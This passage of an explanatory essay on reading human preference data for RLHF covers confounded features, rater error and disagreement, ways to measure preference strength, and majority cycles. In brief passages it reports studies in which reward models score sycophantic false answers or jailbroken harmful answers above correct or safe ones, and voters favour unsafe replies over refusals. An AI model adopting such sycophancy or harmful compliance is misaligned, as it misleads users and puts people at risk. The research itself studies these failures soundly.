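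GPT-4o matched human choices in the AlpacaEval dataset about equally well with and without a constitution. This result is weak evidence about the rules, because GPT-4o already shared most of the raters' preferences. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the response the raters had rejected counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels by default and 66% with a constitution written for them. The constitution clearly contained information about the labels, but a few rules reversing the model's usual standards might have worked about as well.

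Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy" and non-unique summary. If polite responses also tend to be longer, a rule about politeness and a rule about length may predict raters' choices equally well. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a fairly small set of preferences accounts for much of the variation between people. Such a set can be very useful for prediction even if it misdescribes people's reasons.

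### Why a coefficient is not an AMCE

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) can be interpreted causally because the researcher assigns the attributes at random, whereas length, confidence and detail tend to occur together in chatbot responses.

Suppose raters care only about whether a response contains a key fact, and toss a coin if both or neither do. Take 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. In 60 pairs only the longer response has the fact, in 10 only the shorter one has it, and in the other 30 the two don't differ. The longer response wins 60 pairs because of the fact and about 15 by coin toss, or about 75 in all. A regression on length alone would estimate a strong preference for long responses, although no rater has one.

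Adding the key fact to the regression solves the problem only if the analyst measures it well. Suppose the grader overlooks the fact in half of the pairs where it makes a difference. The grader then treats 65 pairs as equal: the 30 that really are, 30 in which only the longer response has the fact, and 5 in which only the shorter one does. The longer response wins 45 of these 65 pairs, or 69%, so length still seems to matter a great deal after the adjustment.

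When a feature that is easy to measure correlates with one that is hard to measure, an analysis tends to attribute raters' preferences to the easy one. This is a serious problem for text, because a computer can count words perfectly but often can't determine whether an answer is right. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objective answers partly because their numerical representation of a response was unlikely to capture correctness.

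The effects of closely overlapping features are also hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues had one feature for matching views the user had stated and another for matching views the user had only implied. They reported the combined effect of the two because the data determined it better than the effect of each.

Adjusting for length can also change the question being answered. The estimates by Movva and colleagues compare responses with the same word count. A developer who wants to know what would happen if the chatbot gave more examples has a different question, because examples make a response longer unless the chatbot cuts something else.

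Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal. Correlations can therefore be very useful for predicting how training will change a chatbot, but they are not enough to show what the raters valued.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate real causes from accidental ones inside the reward model. They divide the model's internal representation of a response into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part, which is meant to hold features such as length and sycophancy. The causal part is trained to predict raters' choices, while training removes from the non-causal part anything that would help predict them. They report that the resulting scores are less sensitive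 to length and sycophancy, and that chatbots trained on them perform better.

But nothing in the comparisons marks length as irrelevant. If raters often pick longer responses, length helps to predict their choices, so training favors keeping it in the causal part. A separate penalty limits how much information that part can hold, but it isn't based on what raters ought to care about either. Calling length non-causal is therefore an assumption, which is reasonable for a padded mathematical solution but doubtful for an explanation that a beginner needed in full.

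### Pairs that differ in one feature

A researcher can isolate the effect of one feature by changing it and leaving everything else alone. For example, the researcher can write a warmer version of a response and ask raters to choose between it and the original. If 65% pick the warmer version, the change in tone caused the imbalance. To study warmth and length together, the researcher can write a short and a long version, each with and without the warmer tone, and pair the four at random.

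Researchers can rarely change one feature of a text without changing others. Adding a caveat makes a response more cautious, but also longer and less confident. A researcher could pad the other version to match the length, but then raters might react to the padding. Some features can't change alone even in principle. Making an uncertain claim sound certain also makes it misleading, so a rater who objects may be objecting to the confident tone or to being misled.

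Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence that such text is hard to write to order. They generated messages from imaginary users, each meant to pressure a chatbot with one assigned tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Two automated judges that weren't told the assignments both detected the intended tactic in 76% of a sample of 210 messages, but both identified it as the main tactic in only 23%. Anyone who rewrites responses should run a similar check, asking judges who don't know the purpose of the study to list every difference they notice. If a language model does the rewriting, having it rewrite both versions also helps, because its style then appears in both.

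Putting two nearly identical responses side by side draws attention to the difference between them. Ninety percent of raters might prefer the version without a small grammatical slip, even if the slip would never decide a choice between two ordinary responses. Such a pair shows which version raters prefer, but not how much of any other quality they would give up to get it. To learn that, the researcher has to let other features vary at the same time.

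The effect may also depend on the prompt, which a researcher can use to test the explanation for the sustainability result. The researcher could add a remark about sustainability to answers about buying a car and to answers about writing a wedding speech. If raters value sustainability and dislike irrelevance, they should prefer the car answers with the remark and the speech answers without it.

### What else a choice can express

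A clean experiment shows what caused a choice, but the reason behind it may still not be a value.

Raters may reward a feature only because they were following instructions. For HH-RLHF, raters were asked to choose the more helpful and honest response in one half of the data and the more harmless response in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each half and tested both on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time, and the model trained on harmlessness did so only 3.7% of the time. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response.

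The two halves also contain different kinds of conversation, so the instructions don't explain the whole difference. Still, an analyst who read each model as a record of what people value would draw opposite conclusions about harmful answers from the two models.

Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. A developer can't tell from choices made under one set of instructions, but could find out by showing the same pairs under several, including one that asks which response the rater personally prefers. Outsiders usually can't check even the simpler matter of whether a finished chatbot behaves as the instructions specified, because companies keep this part of their work closed, as Nathan Lambert points out in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

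Raters can also read the same instruction differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. These raters could have identical values and still disagree about a response. Repeating the question wouldn't expose the problem, since each may apply their own reading consistently. The paper recommends interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same item works differently in different groups.

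A mistaken belief can lead a rater who values truth to pick a false answer. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a response that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and another that agreed with the user, which a reward model picked as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

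The crowdworkers were judging someone else's conversation, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed is unlikely to explain their choices. They probably often couldn't tell which response was right. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It rated the false response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. To check whether a choice rests on a mistaken belief, a researcher can show the rater a reliable source and ask again.

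Haste is harder to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who once gave 47 points out of 100 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and another time gave such a response 1 point. The higher score probably came from careless reading. Haste might also explain part of the preference for headings and lists, because they make a response look well organised before anyone has read it. Recording how long raters take, or asking them a question about the content before they choose, would help distinguish a quick impression from a considered preference.

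Some people really do like lists. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that raters differed more over lists versus paragraphs than over any other feature, and estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Developers have good reason to give people the format they want, but a taste in formatting is different in kind from a concern for honesty. A reward model puts both on the same scale, so a slightly less honest response can get a higher score if it is much better formatted.

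Raters may also answer strategically, because ranking responses by average win rate can reward raters for misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw this point from voting theory and don't report any cases of it among raters. An analyst couldn't tell a single strategic answer from a sincere one without other evidence, such as a group of accounts that vote alike or a rater with a stake in the result.

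### The dispute over preferences and values

Lambert and colleagues list six presumptions that they think RLHF relies on without justification. The most important here is that pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values. Three others are that one model can represent many people by aggregating their preferences, that shifts in those preferences with time and context do no great harm, and that training picks up people's preferences uniformly. The remaining two are that a model's only preferences come from the comparisons, though it may have absorbed others from earlier training text, and that a finite amount of data is enough to find the best behaviour in a complex environment.

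Economists and philosophers have long questioned the link between choice and value. Lambert and colleagues cite Amartya Sen, who distinguished in 1973 between choosing something and judging it to be better, and Albert Hirschman, who pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish they didn't. Similarly, a rater may enjoy a flattering response but disapprove of chatbots that flatter.

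In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values, and that these preferences don't fully represent the values. For example, two raters might both pick a gentle reply over a blunt one, even though one values kindness and the other values effectiveness and thinks people ignore blunt advice. Their choices would differ only when bluntness would work, so no reward score for the original pair could reveal the difference in their values. The paper also argues that some values may be incommensurable, meaning they can't be weighed on a common scale. It proposes instead aligning AI systems with standards that suit the systems' social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

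Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a more damaging claim from psychology. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. A rater's choice is partial evidence of their values if those considerations are their values, but it may be no evidence at all if they are accidents of wording or layout. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but worry more about contested moral and political questions, where people who want to learn about values are most likely to look.

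The best defence of using comparisons to study raters' values is that choices are observable, everyone's choices come in the same form, and no other method works as well.

Observing choices has an advantage over asking about values in the abstract. Nearly everyone approves of both honesty and kindness, so a survey question about each would reveal little, while a choice between an honest reply and a kind one forces a decision. In the experiment on democratic norms by Acharya and colleagues, for example, hardly anyone favoured prosecuting journalists, but many people would accept a candidate who did it. However, researchers observe only the choice of a whole response and have to infer the reason for it, which confounding makes difficult.

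A developer can easily pool a million choices in the same format, but the raters may not have answered the same question. They may have understood "helpful" differently or worked under different instructions. Movva and colleagues warn that the common practice of mixing datasets may combine preferences that contradict each other.

The strongest part of the defence is that comparisons are hard to replace. Someone has to interpret written principles and decide what happens when they conflict. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution can be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which leaves much to the AI model that applies it. Asking raters for their reasons is worthwhile, but people aren't very good at explaining their choices, and 40% of the explanations that Movva and colleagues examined matched none of the features active in the pair.

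Researchers can use more than one source of evidence. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) pairs people's stated preferences with their choices in actual conversations, so an analyst can see where the two disagree, though neither is automatically right. A person who says that honesty matters most and then picks the flattering response may have described an ideal rather than how they usually choose, or may not have noticed the flattery. Showing them the conflict and asking which answer they stand by would give better evidence than the statement or the choice alone.

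The votes against refusals in Chatbot Arena show the limits of the defence. Movva and colleagues confirmed that, in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response rightly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. When the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. Guessing would score 25% on the safety test.

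Most developers would want that change, but nothing in the votes justified it, and more votes of the same kind would have counted against it. Movva and colleagues had to rely on their own judgement about what a chatbot should refuse to do.

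## Interpreting a split vote: error, disagreement or weak preference

Suppose 60% of raters pick one response over another. Every rater may slightly favour that response and pick it 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always pick it while the other 40% never do. A developer who trains the chatbot to give that response goes against nobody's settled view in the first case, but against the view of 40% of raters in the second.

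If each rater answers only once, both populations produce the same data, however many raters there are. Asking the same raters again distinguishes the two populations. In the first, a rater gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, provided the second answer is independent of the first. In the second, everyone repeats their answer. Ten raters would usually be enough to distinguish the populations, since the chance that ten raters from the first would all repeat their answers is about 1 in 700.

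### Raters with no preference

Some raters may not care which response wins, but have to pick one because the form has no other option. If 20% of raters always prefer the first response and the other 80% choose at random, the first response gets about 60% of the votes.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which of these explanations each way of asking raters can distinguish. The table applies the paper's model to four populations that all split 60–40.

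| Population | Same answer twice | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks the first response 60% of the time | 52% | 0% |
| 60% always pick it, 40% never do | 100% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer it, 80% never have a preference | 60% | 80% |
| Every rater prefers it on 20% of occasions and has no preference on the rest | 52% | 80% |

An analyst needs both repeated questions and a "no preference" button to distinguish all four populations, because repeated questions can't separate the first from the last and the button can't separate the first from the second. Given only the 60–40 split, anywhere from 0 to 80% of the answers could have come from raters who had no preference.

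Saravanan and colleagues also show how to measure lasting disagreement. Code a choice of the first response as +1 and the second as −1, and take each rater's average answer over many repetitions. Then

how often two different raters disagree − how often one rater's two answers disagree = ½ × variance of the raters' averages

In the second population, different raters disagree 48% of the time and no rater changes their answer when asked again, so the gap between the two rates is 48 points. In the first population, both rates are 48%, so the gap is zero.

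The same subtraction works for averages over a whole dataset. If different raters disagree on 35% of pairs and individual raters contradict themselves on 23%, lasting differences between people account for the remaining 12 points.

The model assumes that raters with no preference choose evenly between the two responses. If they tend to click the one on the left, the 60% is partly an artefact of position. Showing each response equally often on each side cancels out that bias, but not a habit of picking whichever response looks longer.

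Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on synthetic data. They built three kinds of pair with matching vote splits. The right response was to average out noise for the first kind, personalise the chatbot for the second, and ask raters a further question for the third. A rule that used single forced choices did little better than guessing at telling the three kinds apart. Only a rule that used both repeats and a "no preference" option reliably identified all three.

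### Errors that repeat

When a rater judges the same pair twice, a repeated mistake looks the same as a firm preference. In the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, for example, a rater who believed the false answer would probably have chosen it again. Repeating a comparison measures only consistency, so detecting such a mistake requires outside evidence, such as a reliable source.

A rater who always clicks the left-hand response will choose the same response each time a comparison is repeated in the same order, but will choose the other one if the researcher swaps the sides. Swapping should therefore be standard in any repeat test, because it makes this kind of repeated error easy to catch.

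Raters who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent. This makes them look more certain than they are, which is the opposite of what random error does.

### How often survey respondents contradict themselves

The best measurements come from conjoint experiments. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published studies on subjects such as political candidates, immigrants and housing. They assigned each of 3,289 people to two of the studies. In each study, respondents saw five tables, chose between two profiles in each, and then saw the first table again with the profiles swapped. The researchers excluded respondents who had failed an attention check.

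When a question was repeated, respondents picked the same profile 77% of the time on average, and between 73.0% and 80.7% in the individual studies. Choosing at random would give 50%. None of the 9,472 people in the project's surveys reported noticing a repeated question, so memory probably didn't raise these figures much.

Part of the inconsistency comes from the format. In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues asked about the same policies in a conjoint experiment and in ordinary multiple-choice questions, then repeated both about a week later. Agreement between the two rounds was 79.5% for the conjoint choices and between 86.7% and 97.4% for the ordinary questions. Choosing between two bundles requires people to weigh things against each other, which seems harder to do consistently than stating an opinion.

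To turn agreement into an error rate, Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent truly prefers one of the profiles and reports the other with probability ε. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

Agreement of 75% implies that about 15% of answers are the reverse of what the respondent prefers. These errors pull every choice share towards 50% and every AMCE towards zero. To undo this, the analyst calculates

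corrected AMCE = measured AMCE / (1 − 2ε)

corrected choice share = (measured share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With 75% agreement, an AMCE of 6.25 points becomes 8.8 points, and a 60–40 split becomes 64–36.

The correction can matter more for comparisons between groups, because some groups answer more consistently than others. Suppose an attribute has an AMCE of 10 points in a group with 90% agreement and 8 points in a group with 70% agreement. The corrected AMCEs are 11.2 and 12.6, so the second group now has the larger effect. Clayton and colleagues calculated 4,422 such differences between groups from their eight replications. The correction widened about 82% of them, narrowed 12% and reversed 5%. In one study of migration, Republicans appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners before the correction and less opposed after it.

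### When the correction misleads

The formula treats every inconsistent answer as a mistake about a definite preference. Applying it to populations from the table, which all split 60–40, shows what this implies.

If 60% of raters always pick the first response and 40% never do, raters agree with their own repeated choices 100% of the time, and the correction rightly leaves the share at 60%. If every rater picks the first response 60% of the time, this agreement is 52%, the estimated error rate is 40%, and the corrected share is 100%. That share reasonably describes raters who all lean the same way, but it doesn't show how weak their preference is.

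The correction fails when most raters have no preference. If 20% always prefer the first response and 80% toss a coin, raters asked twice will give the same answer 60% of the time. The corrected estimate would then be that 72% prefer the first response and 28% prefer the second, when the true figures are 20% and zero. Clayton and colleagues require the error rate to be unrelated to what people prefer, and raters who toss a coin break that condition because they have no preference to misreport. The correction is therefore safer for a choice between two politicians than for one between two nearly identical paragraphs.

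Clayton and colleagues also checked whether some comparisons produce more errors than others. They measured agreement on each of 48 pairs of hypothetical news articles in two separate samples. Pairs with high agreement in one sample didn't reliably have high agreement in the other (the correlation was 0.23 and could easily be chance). Differences between types of respondent did recur, with a correlation of 0.85. Younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent.

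This is surprising, since people ought to waver more when the options are closely matched, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But each pair had only about 50 respondents in one sample and 100 in the other, so chance alone would typically shift an estimate by 4 to 6 points. The study could therefore have missed moderate differences between pairs.

### Why raters of chatbot responses disagree

Developers rarely ask the same rater about the same responses twice, so the evidence on chatbot data is less direct. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the datasets MultiPref, which has four raters per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless all the answers were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

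The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who measured disagreement from that file would have underestimated it.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one, and these were among the most common:

| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
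| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than mistakes by raters. The table only partly supports this. Its "errors" are faults in the chatbot's response, which some raters may have missed or minded less. The classification has no category for raters who misread a response or clicked carelessly, and such raters would also produce disagreement on pairs that happen to differ in length. The classifications also depended on judgement. Three of the authors labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

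On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters found one response significantly better and others found the other significantly better. This is better evidence of real disagreement, because weak preferences can't explain it. Having the same raters judge even a few hundred of these pairs again would show how many stand by their original judgments.

Reward models don't reflect these differences well. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models scored the two responses about as far apart when raters' preferences diverged as when raters agreed. On MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, a leading Bradley–Terry model gave the response it scored higher an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs with high agreement.

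A model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response can be better at finding contested pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on HH-RLHF and calculated what fraction of the variation in predicted utility came from the responses themselves. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of the data, 0.77 for the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop correctly indicated that the combined data lacked important information, namely which instructions each rater had followed. But careless raters could cause a similar drop, so the figure isn't enough to identify what is missing.

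### Learning how reliable each rater is

Another approach is to estimate the quality of the raters and the responses together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a reliability b for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(the rater picks A over B) = σ(b × (r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function. A rater with b = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with b = 0 answers at random, and one with b = −1 tends to pick the worse option. The method alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the reliabilities until they settle.

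Shejole and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In one dataset, 4,091 people had made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. The method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the method scored 69.59%, plain Bradley–Terry scored 68.04%, and an older method that also models reliability scored 70.02%. The advantage became large only when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters.

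When workers compare the ages of faces, there is a right answer, so a worker who keeps contradicting everyone else is probably wrong. The same reasoning fails for matters of taste. Suppose 60% of raters always choose short answers and 40% always choose long ones. If a model has one set of scores for everyone and a reliability for each rater, the best fit gives short answers high scores and the 40% a negative reliability. Each choice of a long answer then counts as evidence that short answers are better.

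The choices alone don't show that the 60% are the reliable raters. Changing the sign of every score and every reliability doesn't change the predictions, so fitting the model requires assuming that most raters are reliable. A developer can reasonably use this method to find spammers on factual questions and then apply that list to other data. Using it directly on contested questions would count a minority's votes as evidence for the option they rejected.

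### Identical comparisons, different strengths

Even if no rater ever makes an error, comparisons leave out how strongly people feel. Take the three responses A, B and C again, with 60% of raters ranking them A, B, C and 40% ranking them B, C, A. Here are two sets of utilities that fit those rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who rank B first, in both cases | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raters who rank A first, case 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
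| Raters who rank A first, case 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Mean utility, case 1** | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| **Mean utility, case 2** | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

In case 1, the raters who rank A first like B almost as much, so B has the highest mean utility. In case 2, they barely prefer B to C, and A has the highest mean utility. Each rater makes the same choices in both cases. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled pairs therefore ranks B first in both, which is correct only in case 1.

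Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no other fitting method would avoid this problem (Theorem 3.4). Even with unlimited comparisons of every pair by randomly drawn raters, any procedure that always produces the same scores from the same data will fail to rank the responses by mean utility for some population. The two cases above show why, since the procedure must give the same scores in both, but no single ranking of A and B is right in both.

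The theorem implies that a procedure must fail for some population, but the ranking can still be correct for others, for instance when raters' deviations from the average meet the conditions given earlier.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that neither standard RLHF nor direct preference optimisation can be relied on to find the chatbot with the highest mean utility. If either could, an analyst could work backwards from that chatbot to the mean utilities, but anonymous comparisons don't contain that information.

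When each rater gives only one answer, errors don't help show how strong preferences are, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people with weak preferences contradict themselves more often, but the logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference changes the choice share little more than a fairly strong one.

Suppose every rater values A above B by 0.4 units. Each picks A about 60% of the time. Now suppose 82% of raters value A above B by 1 unit and the other 18% value B above A by 6 units. The majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A again gets about 60% of the votes. But mean utility favours A by 0.4 units in the first population and B by 0.26 in the second.

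### Repeating a comparison to measure strength

Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish those two populations, because a rater's two answers would match 52% of the time in the first and 68% in the second. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) develops this idea into a method for ranking AI models by mean utility.

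The method has a person compare the same two models on the same task several times, estimates that person's utility gap from the results, and averages the estimates over people and tasks. The obvious estimate is the logarithm of wins divided by losses, but it is infinite if one model wins every time. One of their methods uses this instead:

estimated gap = H(wins) − H(losses), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

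With five comparisons, the estimated gap is 0.33 for a 3–2 result, 1.08 for 4–1 and 2.28 for 5–0. These gaps are in units of the Bradley–Terry model's noise, which the method treats as known. Each estimate is rough, but its average error shrinks exponentially as the number of repeats grows.

The number of repeats per person and task therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in mean utility that the ranking has to detect. Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the number of repeats. A simpler method, which caps each estimate at the largest possible gap, needs repeats in proportion to 1/gap², so the same reduction requires 100 times as many. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth in the worst case, although a randomised version needs only a constant number of repeats on average.

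Existing datasets fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao cite 240,000 votes by 90,000 users in Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three votes per user on all subjects combined, let alone on the same comparison.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same known noise level. Otherwise, a careless rater with strong preferences will look like a careful one with weak preferences. Clayton and colleagues found that consistency varies between kinds of people, but they found no clear sign that it varies between pairs, and the method uses variation between pairs to measure strength. Repeated judgments must also be independent, which is hard to believe when someone is judging the same two paragraphs for the fifth time. In the A, B, C example, where nobody makes errors, repetition would reveal nothing about strength.

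### Two different comparisons from each rater

A researcher can also learn more by asking each rater about two different pairs and recording that the same person answered both. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, using a model in which a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. The weights form a vector called the rater's "type". All types have the same length, so raters differ in what they care about but not in how strongly they care overall.

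Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest mean utility. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.4, because the researcher can also generate pairs that differ in any combination of features. In the A, B, C example, raters could compare B with a response halfway between A and C. With utilities that are linear in the features, the raters who rank A first would value that response at 0.5, so they would choose B in case 1 and the halfway response in case 2.

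One comparison per rater is not enough to find out how much people differ. Suppose half of the raters in one population want as much detail as possible, half want as little as possible, and nobody cares about warmth. In another population, raters are split the same way over warmth, and nobody cares about detail. Every pair that differs in both features splits 50–50 in both populations. A very detailed response would divide the first population and make no difference to the second, but a researcher with only one answer from each rater can't tell which population it is.

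A researcher can tell the two populations apart by asking each rater to compare a plain response first with one that is much more detailed and slightly warmer, and then with one that is much more detailed and slightly colder. Raters in the first population choose the detailed response both times or neither time, while raters in the second choose it exactly once.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the entire distribution of types. A single graded comparison, in which raters answer only if their preference is strong, is also enough. Both results assume enough raters and freely chosen pairs. In practice, the earlier problems with changing one feature at a time suggest that it is hard to write, for example, a response that is slightly colder but otherwise the same.

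### Best-of-three choices and rankings

Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can reveal differences in how they rank all three that pairwise vote shares miss. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But if raters pick the best of the three, Y gets no votes in the first population and a third of the votes in the second.

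*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under its model of how people choose, pairwise comparisons can't identify such correlations between the values raters place on different responses, but best-of-three choices can. Without a model of that kind, best-of-three choices don't measure how strongly raters prefer a response. In the A, B, C example, 60% of raters would pick A and 40% would pick B in both cases.

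A full ranking gives even more comparisons per task, with six pairwise comparisons from ranking four profiles. *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) compared rankings with ordinary forced choices in two survey experiments. The estimated AMCEs were similar, but ranking three profiles instead of choosing between two made the standard errors 12–13% smaller, and ranking six made them up to 55% smaller. An ordinary design would need about five times as many respondents to achieve a 55% reduction.

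An analyst who treats a ranking as a set of pairwise choices assumes that a respondent's preferences are consistent from pair to pair and that the order of two profiles doesn't depend on the others on the screen. With six profiles, fewer than 25% of tests showed a violation of the second assumption, and dropping the respondents who violated it barely changed the results. Robinson and colleagues recommend four profiles as a compromise between precision and effort. The analyst should also calculate standard errors by respondent, since the six comparisons in a ranking of four come from a single act of judgement.

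Rankings make the same estimate more precise, but they don't reveal strength. Both cases in the utility table have exactly the same rankings.

### Stated strength and response times

The direct way to learn how strongly a rater prefers one response to another is to ask. Rating scales do this, but raters use them differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters which of two preferences is stronger. For example, a rater who prefers A to B and B to C would also say which of those preferences matters more to them.

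This would separate the two cases. In case 1, where the gap between A and B is 0.1 and the gap between B and C is 0.9, raters who rank A first would say they feel more strongly about B over C. In case 2, where the gaps are reversed, they would say they feel more strongly about A over B. Whether people can answer such questions reliably is unknown. Chittepu and colleagues found that the extra labels improved chatbot training, but their labels came from language models, either through scores already in a dataset or from a model acting as the rater.

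Response times might provide similar information without an extra question. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, evidence accumulates unevenly until it reaches a threshold for one option. A strong preference makes it accumulate faster, so the person decides sooner. Raters who rank A first should therefore choose between A and B slowly in case 1 and quickly in case 2.

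*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, if this model holds, choices and response times together identify a population's average preference, even if nobody recorded which rater gave which answer. The threshold doesn't have to be known, but it must be the same for all raters. Standard datasets don't yet include response times, according to the paper. For chatbot responses, a developer would also have to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent reading, which may take up most of the total.

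All these methods need a way to compare one rater's utilities with another's. Suppose the 40% who rank B first in case 2 feel everything ten times as strongly. Their utilities become 0 for A, 10 for B and 5 for C, and B's mean rises from 0.46 to 4.06, above A's 0.60. But their choices, rankings and answers about which preference is stronger all stay the same.

Ge and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every type has the same length, Aiyer and Shao by assuming that everyone has the same noise level, and the response-time method by assuming that everyone has the same threshold. An analyst who reports mean utility should state which of these assumptions the result depends on, since a reader may accept one and reject another.

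### Choosing what to collect

The right design depends on what the analyst wants to know:

| Question | What to collect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Do raters waver or really disagree? | The same pair twice from the same rater, with the sides swapped | The second answer is independent of the first |
| How many have no preference? | A "no preference" option | Raters use it honestly and not to save effort |
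| Do raters share a mistaken belief? | Choices before and after raters see a reliable source | The source is right and raters trust it |
| What is the AMCE, more precisely? | Rankings of about four profiles | Other profiles on the screen don't affect the order |
| How much do tastes vary, and which go together? | Two different pairs from each rater, or best-of-three choices | The model of utility is roughly right |
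| Which response has the highest mean utility? | Stated strength, response times or many repeats | Utilities are comparable between raters |

Most of this takes little effort if a developer plans for it. The developer can record an anonymous code for each rater and the time of each answer with no extra work from raters. Without the code, nobody can later link two answers by the same person.

Only a sample of comparisons needs to be repeated. About 800 repeats, spread over many raters and pairs, are enough to estimate how often raters make the same choice twice, to within 3 percentage points. That shows roughly how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from raters wavering, but it can't explain the split on each pair. For very important pairs, such as those about medical advice or refusals, it makes sense to ask a few dozen raters twice and offer them a "no preference" option.

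Mean utility is the hardest quantity to estimate, and the methods for estimating it are the least tested on people. If a decision depends on it, the analyst can use two methods with different assumptions, such as one based on raters' stated strength of preference and one based on their response times. If both rank the same response higher, the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on how raters use a scale or how quickly they read.

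## Testing for cycles in the comparisons

In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of reward scores can reproduce this, because scores always put responses in an order. One rater's choices can form a cycle, perhaps just through carelessness. Majority preferences can also form one, even when every rater has a consistent ranking. When majority preferences form a cycle, most raters would prefer another response whichever of the three a chatbot gives.

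### Majorities of consistent raters

Say that a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. They vote like this:

| Comparison | A, B, C raters | B, C, A raters | C, A, B raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2 to 1 |

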